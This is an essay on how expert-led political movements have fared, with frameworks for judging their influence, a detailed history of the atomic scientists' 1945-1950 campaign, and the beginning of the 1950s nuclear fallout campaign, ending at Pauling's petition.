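# How technical expert movements have fared in electoral and grassroots politics

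## What expert movements are and how to judge their results

An expert movement is organized political action led by people whose standing rests on technical knowledge, or by people who acquire that knowledge in order to act. The physicists who helped build the atomic bomb and then campaigned over its control led one, as did the AIDS patients in the United States who learned enough about clinical trials to argue with the scientists running them. The patients had lay expertise, which is technical competence that people gain without formal credentials, usually because the problem affects them. Since 1945 other expert movements have taken on nuclear fallout, the arms race (through the freeze campaign of the 1980s), nuclear power in the United States and West Germany, toxic waste, climate change and the price of AIDS drugs in South Africa. Scientists have marched and run for office as scientists.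 Most recently, people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have entered American elections.

People need credibility as well as knowledge to get a hearing. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes credibility as the capacity to win supporters for a claim and to be accepted as someone who can speak for science. A chemist gets much of it from a degree and a university post, while a patient has to earn it in other ways.

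Expert movements fit awkwardly into the usual definition of a social movement. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) count as political movements only groups that lack power and try to gain it by drawing ordinary citizens into sustained action. They leave out professional lobbies such as the American Medical Association, whose members already have a place in politics. A physicist who advises a president has such a place too. The interesting cases are those where experts find that their place in politics gives them less influence than they expected.

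### Why experts leave the insider strategy

Most experts who want to change a policy start with an insider strategy of advice, testimony, lobbying and personal access to officials. It takes few resources and suits their skills. American scientists had unusual reasons to trust it after the Second World War. Moore (2007), in *Disrupting Science*, records that federal money for scientific research and education rose from $50 million in 1939 to nearly $15 billion in 1970, and that officials consulted scientists on everything from weapons to school lessons. The strategy sometimes works. Even the labor organizer Jane McAlevey, who considers it a poor way to challenge the powerful, grants in *No Shortcuts* (2016) that lawyers and researchers could force car companies to install seat belts.

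Advising officials fails in a few recurring situations. Sometimes officials ignore the advice. Cortright, who has spent decades working in peace campaigns and studying them, observes in *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024) that people take to the streets when the legislative and electoral routes are closed, and return to lobbying and campaigning when those routes open. Sometimes an industry with more money hires more lobbyists and its own specialists, and the expert's information becomes one submission among many. McAlevey's answer to that imbalance is to organize large numbers of people, which she considers the only concrete advantage ordinary people have over elites. Sometimes officials agree with the experts but need a law, which requires votes from legislators who answer to people the experts have never met. Amenta and colleagues point out that politicians fear losing office much more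 than they fear protesters occupying their offices.

Not all activist scientists acted for tactical reasons. Moore describes pacifist scientists of the early 1950s who asked their colleagues to refuse military research as a matter of conscience and expected little from government or organized politics. Others believed that citizens had a right to the facts and would decide sensibly once they had them. By the late 1960s radical scientists wanted to remake society altogether, and they disrupted their own profession's meetings to make that case. Moore argues that these campaigns helped to weaken scientists' political authority, although scientific claims came to matter more in political disputes. The Vietnam War, pollution and other things were also eroding that authority, so her history cannot isolate the effect of activism. Experimenters have since tested directly whether campaigning reduces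 public trust in scientists.

### Mobilizing and organizing

Experts who decide they need the public can involve it by mobilizing or organizing. Mobilizing means getting people who already agree to act once, for example to march, sign a petition or vote. Organizing means building lasting groups whose members recruit others and learn to lead.

The distinction owes much to the political scientist Hahrie Han, who studied two national organizations, one working on health and the other on the environment. She compared pairs of local chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities but differed in how many people they got involved. In an interview with Good Authority, a political science site, she described three models. "Lone wolves" rely on information, such as legal briefs, public comments and research, and involve hardly anyone. Mobilizers involve many people but do not invest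 in them. Organizers recruit people and then train them, changing what they want from politics and what they can do in it. The most active chapters combined organizing with mobilizing. Han uses the same combination to explain the field operation of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, in which 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighborhood teams and brought in 2.2 million volunteers.

The pairing is sensible, but Han picked the chapters because their results differed, so an unusually gifted local leader could explain both the good practice and the good turnout. Her field experiments support the narrower claim that people are more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when an organization responds to their goals and treats them as part of a continuing relationship.

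McAlevey distinguishes mobilizing from organizing more sharply. She complains that mobilizing keeps bringing out the same committed activists while paid staff make the decisions. Organizing has to reach people who do not think of themselves as activists and let them help plan the strategy. By that test, much of experts' grassroots work is mobilizing at best, since an appeal to colleagues on a mailing list reaches people who were already persuaded. Mobilizing is also much easier. Han notes that collecting 1,000 signatures once took weeks of going door to door and now takes a few hours and a well-targeted email.

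A large membership is not enough, however. The Townsend Plan, an American campaign for old-age pensions, gained almost a million members very quickly in 1934 but, as Amenta and colleagues recount, could not present coherent testimony to Congress. Its staff had become good at recruiting but had neglected lobbying. Opponents then used its promise of $200 a month, which had attracted elderly members, to attack the more modest bill it actually sponsored. Expert movements tend to give excellent testimony but have few members, which is the main reason they look for allies.

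### Coalitions, and why they quarrel

A coalition is an agreement between organizations with different aims to work for a shared demand. Experts bring credibility and information. Unions, churches and local groups bring members, money and experience of conflict, including of carrying on after a defeat. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, review several dozen studies and conclude that coalitions form more easily when individuals already have ties to both sides, the partners' beliefs are compatible, and all of them face a threat. They particularly emphasize "bridge builders", people who belong to more than one group and can explain each to the other.

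Groups can work together without having the same reasons. In the American campaign against adulterated food in the late nineteenth century, farmers distrusted eastern big business, temperance women believed that impure food led to drink, and a consumers' league represented households. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that this loose agreement is enough for a casual alliance, but that groups which meet every week and plan events together need to have more in common.

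A fight over a laboratory in Boston shows what happens when allies share less. In 2003 Boston University's medical campus planned a high-security laboratory to study dangerous diseases in Roxbury, a largely poor and Black part of the city. Residents of nearby housing projects organized against it after an official brushed off their questions at a public meeting. Peace and anti-weapons activists from better-off parts of the metropolitan area soon joined them. Beamish and Luebbers (2009), in *Alliance Building across Social Movements*, interviewed both groups. The residents knocked on doors, packed meetings and demanded "No Biolab". The outsiders collected the signatures of 165 scientists and other experts, and helped to draft a state bill that would regulate the laboratory if the university built it. The outsiders saw the bill as another way to fight the laboratory, but the residents thought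 it amounted to permission to build it.

That dispute includes most of the friction that expert movements meet. Experts prefer precise, qualified claims, while campaigns need demands short enough for a placard. A social psychologist who spent two years observing, joining and interviewing scientists in climate protests made a similar point in Rationale Magazine: scientific training rewards restraint and uncertainty, while activism calls for urgency and moral clarity. Organizers can hear a scientist's honest caveats as evasion, and scientists can worry that an opponent will exploit an inaccurate detail in a slogan.

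They also reach decisions differently. Scientists try to persuade qualified peers for as long as it takes, and a lone dissenter may turn out to be right. An election takes place on a fixed day and counts every vote equally, and a coalition facing a legislator's deadline cannot wait to resolve every objection. Van Dyke and Amos note that groups without a hierarchy, where everyone shares in each decision, often struggle in coalitions.

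Differences of class, race and political habit divided the Roxbury coalition more deeply than any argument about wording. Residents feared that white progressives with more resources would take the funding and the leadership, as they believed had happened before. Some peace activists complained privately that guilty liberals had handed the campaign to people who lacked experience. Yet the coalition held together. Beamish and Luebbers credit the partners' gradual affirmation of each other's causes and the commitments they developed across both movements. One peace activist recalled an explicit understanding that the campaign belonged to the residents. Neither the petition nor the street protests had changed the city's support for the laboratory, so the case is evidence of how alliances survive, not of how they win.

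Money can change which aims a movement emphasizes, even without an open quarrel between allies. When the Ogoni people of Nigeria sought help from Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, they played down their main aim, autonomy, and stressed pollution. Allies can also cause problems by being disruptive, and researchers have run experiments on whether a movement's radicals help or harm its moderates.

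An expert movement usually wants to raise the salience of its issue, meaning the weight that voters or politicians give it compared with others. But success brings its own difficulty. Meyer (2000), in *Claiming Credit*, draws on the political scientist Thomas Rochon to describe how the wider public then takes up the idea, adapts it to existing beliefs, and accepts new people as authorities on it. Higher salience can also split allies. Feminists for Life, an anti-abortion group, worked with other American feminists on domestic violence until abortion became a prominent issue for the feminist movement after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, and then struggled to find partners.

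### Four questions for every case

Asking whether a movement "succeeded" is a poor way to judge its results. Amenta and colleagues point out that a group can miss its stated goal and still win a great deal for the people it represents, and that it can also leave them worse off by provoking a backlash. Four narrower questions make it easier to compare campaigns as different as those over a test ban and a drug trial.

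- What policy changed? It helps to separate getting an issue onto the agenda, shaping the text of a law, passing it and enforcing it, because researchers find that protest has most influence at the agenda stage.
- Which alliances did the movement make or lose, including its ties to political parties?
- How did its members handle conflicts among themselves, above all between experts and organizers?
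- What survived ten years later?

The last question is whether a movement gains durable power, meaning influence that outlasts the first wave of attention through laws, institutions, members or a party's commitment. Amenta and colleagues rank continuing leverage over politics above any single benefit because it makes the next campaign easier. The ten-year cutoff is arbitrary, but it is long enough for several elections and for a founding staff to move on. In an influential study of American protest groups, the sociologist William Gamson allowed as many as seventy years for a goal to come about, which Meyer considers far too generous. It is too early to judge campaigns about advanced AI by the ten-year standard.

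### Why credit is hard to assign

The four questions are about what happened, and it is harder to judge how much of it the movement caused. Amenta and colleagues examined 45 journal articles from 2001 to 2009 that covered 54 movements or organizations, and in about 70 percent of those cases the influence was strong or moderate. But scholars mostly study the biggest movements. Only 3 of the 24 analyses of labor, Black civil rights and feminism found weak influence or none, while 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements found weak, absent or negative influence. Expert movements are usually small, and several have fought over military policy, which Amenta and colleagues list among the areas hardest for any movement to shift, so a skeptical starting point seems fair.

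A deeper problem, according to Meyer, is that the conditions that produce a movement often produce the policy change as well. Suppose a group of chemists wants a state to ban a solvent that seeps into wells. The legislature has 100 members, and a ban needs 51 votes but has only 30 in January. In February a tanker spills the solvent into a reservoir. The spill leads the news for weeks, and the chemists' group grows from 40 members to 4,000. The manufacturer, which has a substitute ready, stops fighting the ban. In June the ban passes with 56 votes. The chemists' newsletter credits their campaign with winning over 26 legislators, but the spill may explain both those votes and the group's growth.

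The state next door has the same television stations, the same manufacturer and the same 30 supporters in January, but no chemists' campaign. There the ban gets 48 votes in June and fails, then passes two years later. So 18 of the 26 votes would probably have moved anyway. The chemists can plausibly claim the other eight and, since the ban would have failed without them, two years of cleaner wells. That is a real achievement, but much smaller than the one described in the newsletter.

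Even this estimate could be wrong. Eight is too high if the chemists organized where they did because legislators there were already inclined to listen, and too low if legislators in neighboring areas read the chemists' testimony. Ten years later, the history will probably come from a retired chemist, because the parents who knocked on doors around the reservoir disbanded after the vote and kept no files.

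Meyer finds that pattern in real movements. Organizations that last have an office, a press list and a reason to tell the story, and they tend to be moderate, so accounts of how change came about emphasize lobbying over street protest. It is especially hard to claim credit for broad benefits such as clean air, because no particular group sees them as its own and every politician can take a share. Groups can also understate their success, since announcing victory may lose them donors. Meyer notes that organizations on both sides of the abortion dispute routinely declare defeat after the same court ruling.

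Honest observers can disagree widely about what a movement achieved, as Cortright's own history shows. He had helped to found Win Without War, a national coalition against the invasion of Iraq. In December 2011, as the last American troops left the country, a White House official called to thank him and other antiwar activists, saying that the withdrawal would not have been possible without them. Cortright believes the official was probably right. The scholars Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas concluded instead that Obama's election doomed the antiwar movement, because so many Democrats stopped taking part once their party held the White House. George W. Bush's administration had negotiated the withdrawal agreement in late 2008. The call is weak evidence because it came from an office whose job was to keep activists friendly. What opponents say in private is usually better evidence, since they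 have no motive to flatter. On the eve of the invasion in 2003, Bush told the prime ministers of Spain and Portugal that he had to move at once because public opinion would not improve. The remark suggests that opposition to the war affected its timing, though it did not prevent the invasion.

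## The atomic scientists' campaign, 1945 to 1950

The first large expert movement of the postwar years began inside the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. Most of the movement's members were young working scientists who had never lobbied anyone. In less than a year they helped defeat one bill on atomic energy and pass another. They failed to put atomic weapons under international control, which mattered more to them.

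*A Peril and a Hope* (Smith, 1965) describes how the scientists organized at each site and then formed a federation. Smith wrote as an insider. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, she had lived at Los Alamos, was friendly with its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and later helped to edit the movement's journal. Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* uses FBI records to show how anticommunism damaged the scientists. Drueding's undergraduate thesis, *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), draws heavily on both books and is a useful guide to them.

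### Laboratory scientists against their own leaders

A few scientists had tried to influence policy from the inside during the war. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, hoping to prevent an arms race, but they dismissed the idea. In June 1945 a group at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the government a report warning that using the bomb would start such a race, but the report had little effect. The government took scientific advice from a panel of four senior men: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Lower-ranking scientists doubted that any of the four would dissent.

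On October 3, 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted by the War Department, to control atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. The commission would have had custody of all ores, plants, patents and technical information, and could have banned the release of anything it wanted kept secret. Histories differ on the penalties. Garisto, a science writer who wrote about the campaign for the American Physical Society, mentions up to ten years in prison. Drueding gives thirty years for someone who passed on information intending to harm the United States.

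The bill neither required nor barred military officers in the top posts, and Drueding concedes that it was not an open grab for military power. Scientists at Chicago still expected an Army man to be administrator and a Navy man to be his deputy. They also objected that the bill said almost nothing about peaceful uses and made no allowance for a future international agreement. One Oak Ridge physicist thought that any foreign scientist reading it would conclude that the Americans were preparing to bomb them.

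May allowed one day of hearings, on October 9, and called witnesses close to the War Department. That evening the physicist Leo Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago, and the laboratories began telegraphing and telephoning one another. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for publication endorsing the bill as the product of "well-informed and experienced consideration". Compton did not sign. The physicist Herbert Anderson wrote to a colleague that his confidence in all four leaders was shaken. He suspected that "these worthy men were duped" and had never seen the bill.

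Scientists at Los Alamos were divided. On October 16 Willy Higinbotham, who led their association, told the Chicago group that he could report no unanimity. One reason was loyalty to Oppenheimer. Drueding offers another. Oppenheimer had let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work freely, while the Army had kept those at Chicago and Oak Ridge in separate compartments, which made them more determined to end the secrecy.

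After protests from the laboratories, May held a second day of hearings on October 18, at which Szilard and Anderson attacked the bill. Oppenheimer still supported it, but he told Congress that "you could do almost anything under that bill". Compton criticized the secrecy provisions, but he privately complained to his brother that "scientific boys" had confused matters by airing their views to Congressmen. He wanted activists to make clear that they spoke as citizens and not as scientists, though he did not apply this restriction to his own advice.

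The laboratories sent a rotating group of representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. By the end of October the scientists had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported at the time that scientists were acting like "the world's guilty men" and that a House committee had received so many of their protests that it had begun to rewrite the bill. Truman's administration began to back away from the bill in early November, and by December it was dead in the Senate.

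The scientists had help inside the government. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the War Department had sent the bill to Congress without the usual Bureau of the Budget review, and that John Snyder, a senior official close to the president, gave Truman a critical analysis of it. The scientists were therefore only partly responsible for the victory, but May had planned to finish in a day, and the delay they won gave the other critics time to be heard.

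### What the scientists accepted in the Atomic Energy Act

The Senate set up a special committee on atomic energy under Brien McMahon, an ambitious young Democrat from Connecticut. Its hearings opened on November 27, with scientists as the main witnesses and the physicist Edward Condon, head of the National Bureau of Standards, as adviser. The scientists taught the senators basic nuclear physics, and some also spoke about matters well beyond physics. According to a newspaper report headlined *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard estimated that the United States would need ten years and $20 billion a year to disperse its industry and population against atomic attack, while the Soviet Union would need two or three years.

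McMahon introduced his own bill on December 20. It created a full-time civilian commission, made it the only producer of fissionable material, and kept penalties within the limits of the existing Espionage Act. Any later international agreement would override the bill. A young lawyer on the committee's staff had written it with obvious help from the Chicago scientists. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a large union federation, supported it, as did the League of Women Voters and the General Federation of Women's Clubs. In Hollywood, a committee of progressive artists and professionals held a rally at which, according to the Wisconsin Center for Film and Theater Research, the actor Vincent Price read an antinuclear poem.

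The bill went smoothly until February 16, 1946, when news broke that Canada had arrested twenty-two people for passing information to the Soviet Union. Letters supporting the bill almost stopped. General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military commander, blamed leaks on "loose talk among irresponsible scientists". In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could inspect all the commission's business.

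Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist with no political training, went to Washington and won the backing of General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff. With that support, he persuaded Vandenberg to confine the board to military applications. Some colleagues thought he could have got more, but none of their groups opposed the compromise.

The scientists did less well on secrecy. In the original bill, atomic information was open unless the commission restricted it. By April the senators had reversed that rule and changed the section's title from "dissemination" of information to "control". The federation's leaders decided to drop their objections and push for quick passage. The Senate approved the bill on June 1. The House added seventy-one amendments and approved it on July 20 by 265 votes to 79.

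A joint committee of the two houses then removed a House provision for military members on the commission, which the scientists counted as a victory. The committee kept wide powers for the FBI and the death penalty for deliberate leaks, so the scientists, who had attacked the May-Johnson bill partly for its severe punishments, ended up supporting a law with a harsher one. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

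### The National Committee on Atomic Information

In November 1945 the federation joined eleven civilian organizations in founding the National Committee on Atomic Information. The cooperating groups included the CIO and its rival, the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the Federal Council of Churches, the League of Women Voters and the National Council of Jewish Women (Kerwin 2012, *National Committee on Atomic Information Records*). The committee supplied articles, broadcasts and speakers in nontechnical language. By June 1946 it had sold 30,000 copies of a leaflet called *Education for Survival*, which told readers how to run a local forum and urged them to write to their representatives. The committee's newsletter for affiliated groups reached 10,000 people.

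The partners used this material in their own ways. The League put civilian and international control at the top of its two-year agenda. Three hundred young Congregationalists acted out the Senate hearings at a summer conference. Most of the examples Drueding found in Smith's book involve women's groups, so it is hard to tell how much the unions did.

The scientists were more willing to share the platform with their partners than to share decisions. *Education for Survival* rested on three points the scientists had already settled: the bomb could not be kept secret, there was no defense against it, and it required world control. The partners brought audiences, and the scientists provided the content and later much of the money. In Hahrie Han's terms, the committee mobilized other groups' members and left the organizing to those groups. This was efficient, and the partners had asked for information.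 But the arrangement gave them little reason to keep the committee going once the scientists' money ran out, and it dissolved in 1948.

Suspicion of communism damaged the movement much sooner. In July 1946 J. Parnell Thomas, a Republican congressman, tried to stop the McMahon bill by reading the House a report on "subversive activities" at Oak Ridge. Its evidence included the scientists' support for world government and their letters to foreigners. It also claimed, falsely, that the CIO was trying to unionize everyone at the site, so the movement's enemies could use its link with labor against it too. Higinbotham, by now the federation's chairman, became alarmed and warned his colleagues that the attacks could destroy the federation and the committee. He also began watching for people who followed the communist line.

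Daniel Melcher, the committee's director, was the obvious target, because some in the federation thought his writings echoed that line. Early that month he had protested to the committee's executives that he was being red-baited. On July 26, the day Congress passed the final bill, two men from the federation met Attorney General Tom Clark. An FBI informer reported that one of them feared a communist takeover and that Clark offered to check any names he received. Wang believes the visitors were Higinbotham and Joseph Rush.

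There is no sign that the federation gave Clark any names. Two days later the committee's executives fired Melcher, saying they needed a more qualified director with "a bigger name". Thirteen of the fourteen staff resigned. Condon left Einstein's fundraising committee the next week, though he was careful not to call it a protest.

Higinbotham had grounds for his fear, since Thomas had nearly turned the House debate into a loyalty hearing. Firing Melcher was still a mistake, because the movement lost the people who ran its largest alliance and satisfied nobody who mattered. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, passed to the White House an informant's theory that the entire McMahon committee was a Soviet espionage scheme. Replacing the director of an educational charity would not have reassured anyone who believed that. Fourteen years later SANE, a group opposed to nuclear testing, made much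 the same mistake.

### Teaching the public

The scientists believed that people who understood the facts about the bomb would reach the same conclusions they had. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that "to the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy". They had many people to persuade. In an October 1945 poll cited in Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, only 17 percent of Americans wanted the new United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs.

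The movement's main teaching text was *One World or None*, a book of essays published in March 1946 that sold almost 100,000 copies at a dollar each. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had seen the ruins of Hiroshima, described the same kind of bomb falling on New York. Condon explained how easily someone could hide a bomb in a crate. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that another industrial country could build one in about six years, while Groves was talking of sixty, and the Soviet Union did it in four. The essays on inspection and world government were much more speculative, but the editors placed several of them alongside the technical ones. The final chapter asked readers to discuss the book, keep themselves informed and tell their representatives that they were aware of the problem.

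Elmer Davis, a political commentator who had run the government's wartime information office, reviewed it under the title "No World, If Necessary". He found the scientists convincing on physics but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics, of the difficulty of getting things done". Drueding replies that Davis had no solution either, and treats the criticism as an attempt to keep scientists in their place. That is too easy on the scientists. Davis was sympathetic enough to use the campaign's fact sheets when he discussed the bomb in his own broadcasts. His objection was that people can know what an atomic bomb does to a city without knowing how to persuade a rival state to give it up.

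The radio campaign also failed to tell the public what to ask for. In February 1946 Higinbotham asked the War Advertising Council, which produced public service announcements, to make the case for world control. From late summer its messages ran on popular programs, including Bob Hope's and *Amos 'n' Andy*. They told listeners that they were sitting on a keg of dynamite and should read the newspapers and form discussion groups. The scientists disagreed among themselves about what listeners should demand, and they could not raise the money for a pamphlet to go with the broadcasts. Melillo blames the campaign's failure for helping to make the arms race possible, but this overstates how much radio announcements could have influenced Soviet policy.

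The scientists did look for political expertise, but sometimes late. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Concur On Civil Control Of Atomic Power* (1946) reported that 109 natural and social scientists met over a weekend to discuss government control of the atom. They unanimously disapproved of a military monopoly, almost three months after Truman had signed the Atomic Energy Act.

### Why international control failed

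For a few weeks in the spring of 1946, international control looked possible. A State Department board chaired by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, proposed an international authority that would run every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. Dean Acheson's committee, which had appointed the board, endorsed this approach in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* and saw little hope in merely policing a promise to "outlaw" atomic weapons. Higinbotham recalled that the scientists clasped "the new bible in our hands and went out to ring doorbells".

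Truman had already chosen Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Oppenheimer responded, "We're lost", and Higinbotham wrote in his journal that the news made him quite sick. Neither the federation nor any other movement group said anything in public. They hoped to influence Baruch through his scientific advisers and left the political maneuvering to the better-connected Oppenheimer, even though the scientists had beaten May-Johnson by refusing to trust well-placed friends.

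Baruch added tougher enforcement, insisting that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. Days after he spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries promise not to make atomic weapons and destroy any they had. Acheson's committee had already rejected a similar arrangement, and neither side would give way on the veto. On July 1 the United States began testing atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific. The first bomb immediately sank only two of seventy-three ships, and many Americans concluded that the scientists had exaggerated.

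The negotiations also came close to a fair test of the scientists' faith in facts. The scientists worried that the foreign experts at the United Nations might not receive enough information to see the case for control, but the experts received enough to agree. On September 26, 1946, their committee, which included the Soviet delegation, reported that there was no technical barrier to control. It deliberately avoided saying whether control was politically possible. Baruch later called this almost the last thing on which the American and Soviet governments agreed. By March 1947 the scientists had all but given up, and in the spring of 1948 the talks formally ended in deadlock.

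Even if the scientists had won American public support, it could have changed only the American position. The Soviet Union had, in practice, no voters for the campaign to reach. Truman might have dropped the demand on the veto under enough domestic pressure, but there is no evidence in the record that Stalin would then have accepted foreign managers in Soviet mines.

### Debt, tax rules and loyalty investigations

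The federation was also running out of money. It spent about $23,000 in the first eight months of 1946 and was $10,000 in debt by the end of the summer. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a fundraising body chaired by Einstein, had raised nearly $100,000 with its first appeal, but it could not share that money with the federation because tax-exempt funds could not pay for lobbying. Some leaders wanted the federation to become an educational charity too. The member associations refused, since the change would have barred them from lobbying for specific laws and required them to present both sides of every question. In December 1946 they founded a separate educational association instead, with $13,600 from Einstein's committee.

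This arrangement sustained the teaching but left the lobbying short of money. Letters in the Emergency Committee's files, including those by Hanszen and Higinbotham (1947), show some of the practical problems. Harry Hanszen, a Houston businessman, declined to organize a local campaign because Rice Institute needed all his time. In June 1947 Higinbotham had heard only that the committee was considering a full-time scientist, and he recommended a colleague who wanted the job. That December a group in Berkeley complained that it could not work efficiently because it was short of funds.

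Some local efforts were promising. In North Carolina in 1946, the Oak Ridge association shared the cost of a conference series with the state university and the World Federalists, who campaigned for world government. One federalist was so impressed that he offered to repay most of the association's share. The movement never had enough of these partners to replace its national donors.

The trustees of Einstein's committee could not agree on what they were raising money for. Some wanted full world government, others wanted to be patient with the United Nations, and the chemist Harold Urey was considering an alliance against totalitarian states. In April 1948 only eight of the twelve members signed a statement calling for more education. Their professional fundraiser told them he could not sell an appeal that took no position, and in June they stopped asking for money. The organizations that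 depended on their funding soon closed.

Loyalty investigations put activists' careers at risk, because many physics jobs required a security clearance. In March 1948 Thomas, now chairman of the House Un-American Activities Committee, called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". He cited Condon's acquaintances and his pending clearance, which a backlog had delayed. The federation, the American Physical Society and Harvard's physics department defended Condon, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him in July. Thomas's committee never withdrew the charge, and Condon was still under suspicion when he left government and, later, industry.

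Less famous scientists had fewer defenders. In January 1950 the computer pioneer John Mauchly lost his clearance after someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy. Civilian control had by then been the law for more than three years. The commission cleared the physicist Robert Vought in 1949, after he had taken a job elsewhere (Wang 2016, *A State of Rumor*).

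Soviet espionage was real, but investigators found little evidence against the movement itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI* quotes a bureau memo saying that an inquiry had not found the federation to be "Communist dominated". The Navy had nevertheless sent one of its scientists, apparently against his wishes, to join a local chapter and report on it.

The pressure changed how scientists spoke. In May 1948, four members of the new educational association proposed sorting public statements into scientific facts, disputed matters and individual opinions, and having the association distance itself from the last two. This was stricter than what Compton had asked for in 1945.

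Smith attributes the movement's end mainly to the deadlock at the United Nations and to the advisory posts that gave scientists influence without a campaign. Drueding, following Wang, gives more weight to anticommunism. The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. The debt and the collapse of the talks came before the worst of the clearance cases, so red-baiting did not start the decline. But it removed Melcher's staff in 1946, and by 1948 it had made restarting the movement dangerous for anyone who needed a government job.

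### A civilian commission and an arms race

The domestic victory lasted, but it changed less than the scientists had hoped. Civilians ran atomic energy from 1947 on, and Garisto credits the campaign with shaping the next half-century of science in government. Yet the president could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought it necessary. Civilian control neither slowed the building of bombs nor protected scientists from political tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) reported that in August 1949 the Senate voted to require FBI investigations of everyone holding one of the commission's research fellowships. Oppenheimer had recommended an insider strategy to the young scientists, but five years later the commission stripped him of his own clearance, in what Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* calls a humiliating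 show trial.

The scientists' international failure was much larger than their success in Congress, since the arms race had driven most of them into politics. But it is a poor measure of their skill. Congress gave them hearings, sympathetic senators and a date for a vote, and they learned to use all three within weeks. They had no comparable means of changing the policies of two mutually hostile governments at once.

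The national coalition with unions, churches and women's groups did not survive the decade. But the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which began as the Chicago group's newsletter in December 1945, outlived the committees that had paid for it, and so did the federation. When Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks dismissed Allen Astin, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, in 1953, members of the federation and other scientific societies quickly organized a protest, as Physics Today's *Political currents* recounts. Astin kept his job. In 1962, Szilard started a fund to help elect sympathetic candidates to Congress.

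## The campaign against nuclear fallout, 1954 to 1963

Opponents of nuclear testing in the 1950s had a more immediate subject than the atomic scientists of the 1940s, who had warned Americans about a possible war. Tests were already dropping radioactive debris, called fallout, on people in peacetime. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini with about 1,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

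### Strontium-90 and the argument over small doses

People worried most about strontium-90, which takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity. A large nuclear explosion throws it into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring it down. Because it behaves chemically like calcium, plants absorb it from the soil, cows eat the plants, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for parents from the Committee for Nuclear Information, estimated that about half the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk. In sufficient quantity, strontium-90 can cause leukemia and bone cancer.

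The dispute was over how much harm small doses of radiation did. In 1956 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that geneticists agreed that "any radiation dose, however small, can induce some mutations", nearly all of them harmful. The panel said too little was known about most other questions. *The Atomic American* (Robey, 2017) shows how both sides then argued from the same data. Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that fallout exposed Americans to less radiation than cosmic rays or medical X-rays did. He was right, but people choose to have X-rays and could not choose to avoid fallout. A strontium-90 researcher writing for the American Scientific Affiliation in 1959 rejected comparisons with the risk of driving for the same reason.

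Supporters of testing tended to describe the harm in percentages, and opponents in numbers of children. A 0.2 percent rise in birth defects sounds negligible, but it means 3,000 more affected children if 1.5 million worldwide would have had such defects anyway. Neither figure is misleading, and choosing between them is not a scientific question. On *The Press and the People*, a WGBH television program of the period, a professor complained that newspapers had dwelt on early disagreements among scientists that better data had quickly resolved.

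The commission damaged its credibility through secrecy. In November 1954 its director of biology and medicine told its advisers that strontium-90 had increased in New York's milk and cautioned against using milk from heavily contaminated areas, but in public the commission kept playing down the danger. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) adds that the commission had secretly gathered more than 1,500 human tissue samples, many from dead children whose parents had not consented.

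The issue reached voters in 1956, when Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate, proposed stopping hydrogen bomb tests. According to Time's *The H-Bomb Argument*, his campaign manager gave in only because the bomb was a way to talk about peace, and a Caltech geochemist flew in to advise on the speech. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, accused Stevenson of distorting the data to frighten people. Most Americans had not yet heard of strontium when the test ban became a partisan issue. Stevenson lost the election.

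### Pauling's petition

In May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, spoke about fallout at Washington University in St. Louis. He then drafted an appeal with two professors there, the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, who had been a target of loyalty investigations in the 1940s. They wrote that each test "spreads an added burden of radioactive elements over every part of the world" and called for an international agreement to stop testing. About 2,000 American scientists had signed by early June. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a version with 9,235 signatures, and the total eventually reached 11,021, from 49 countries.

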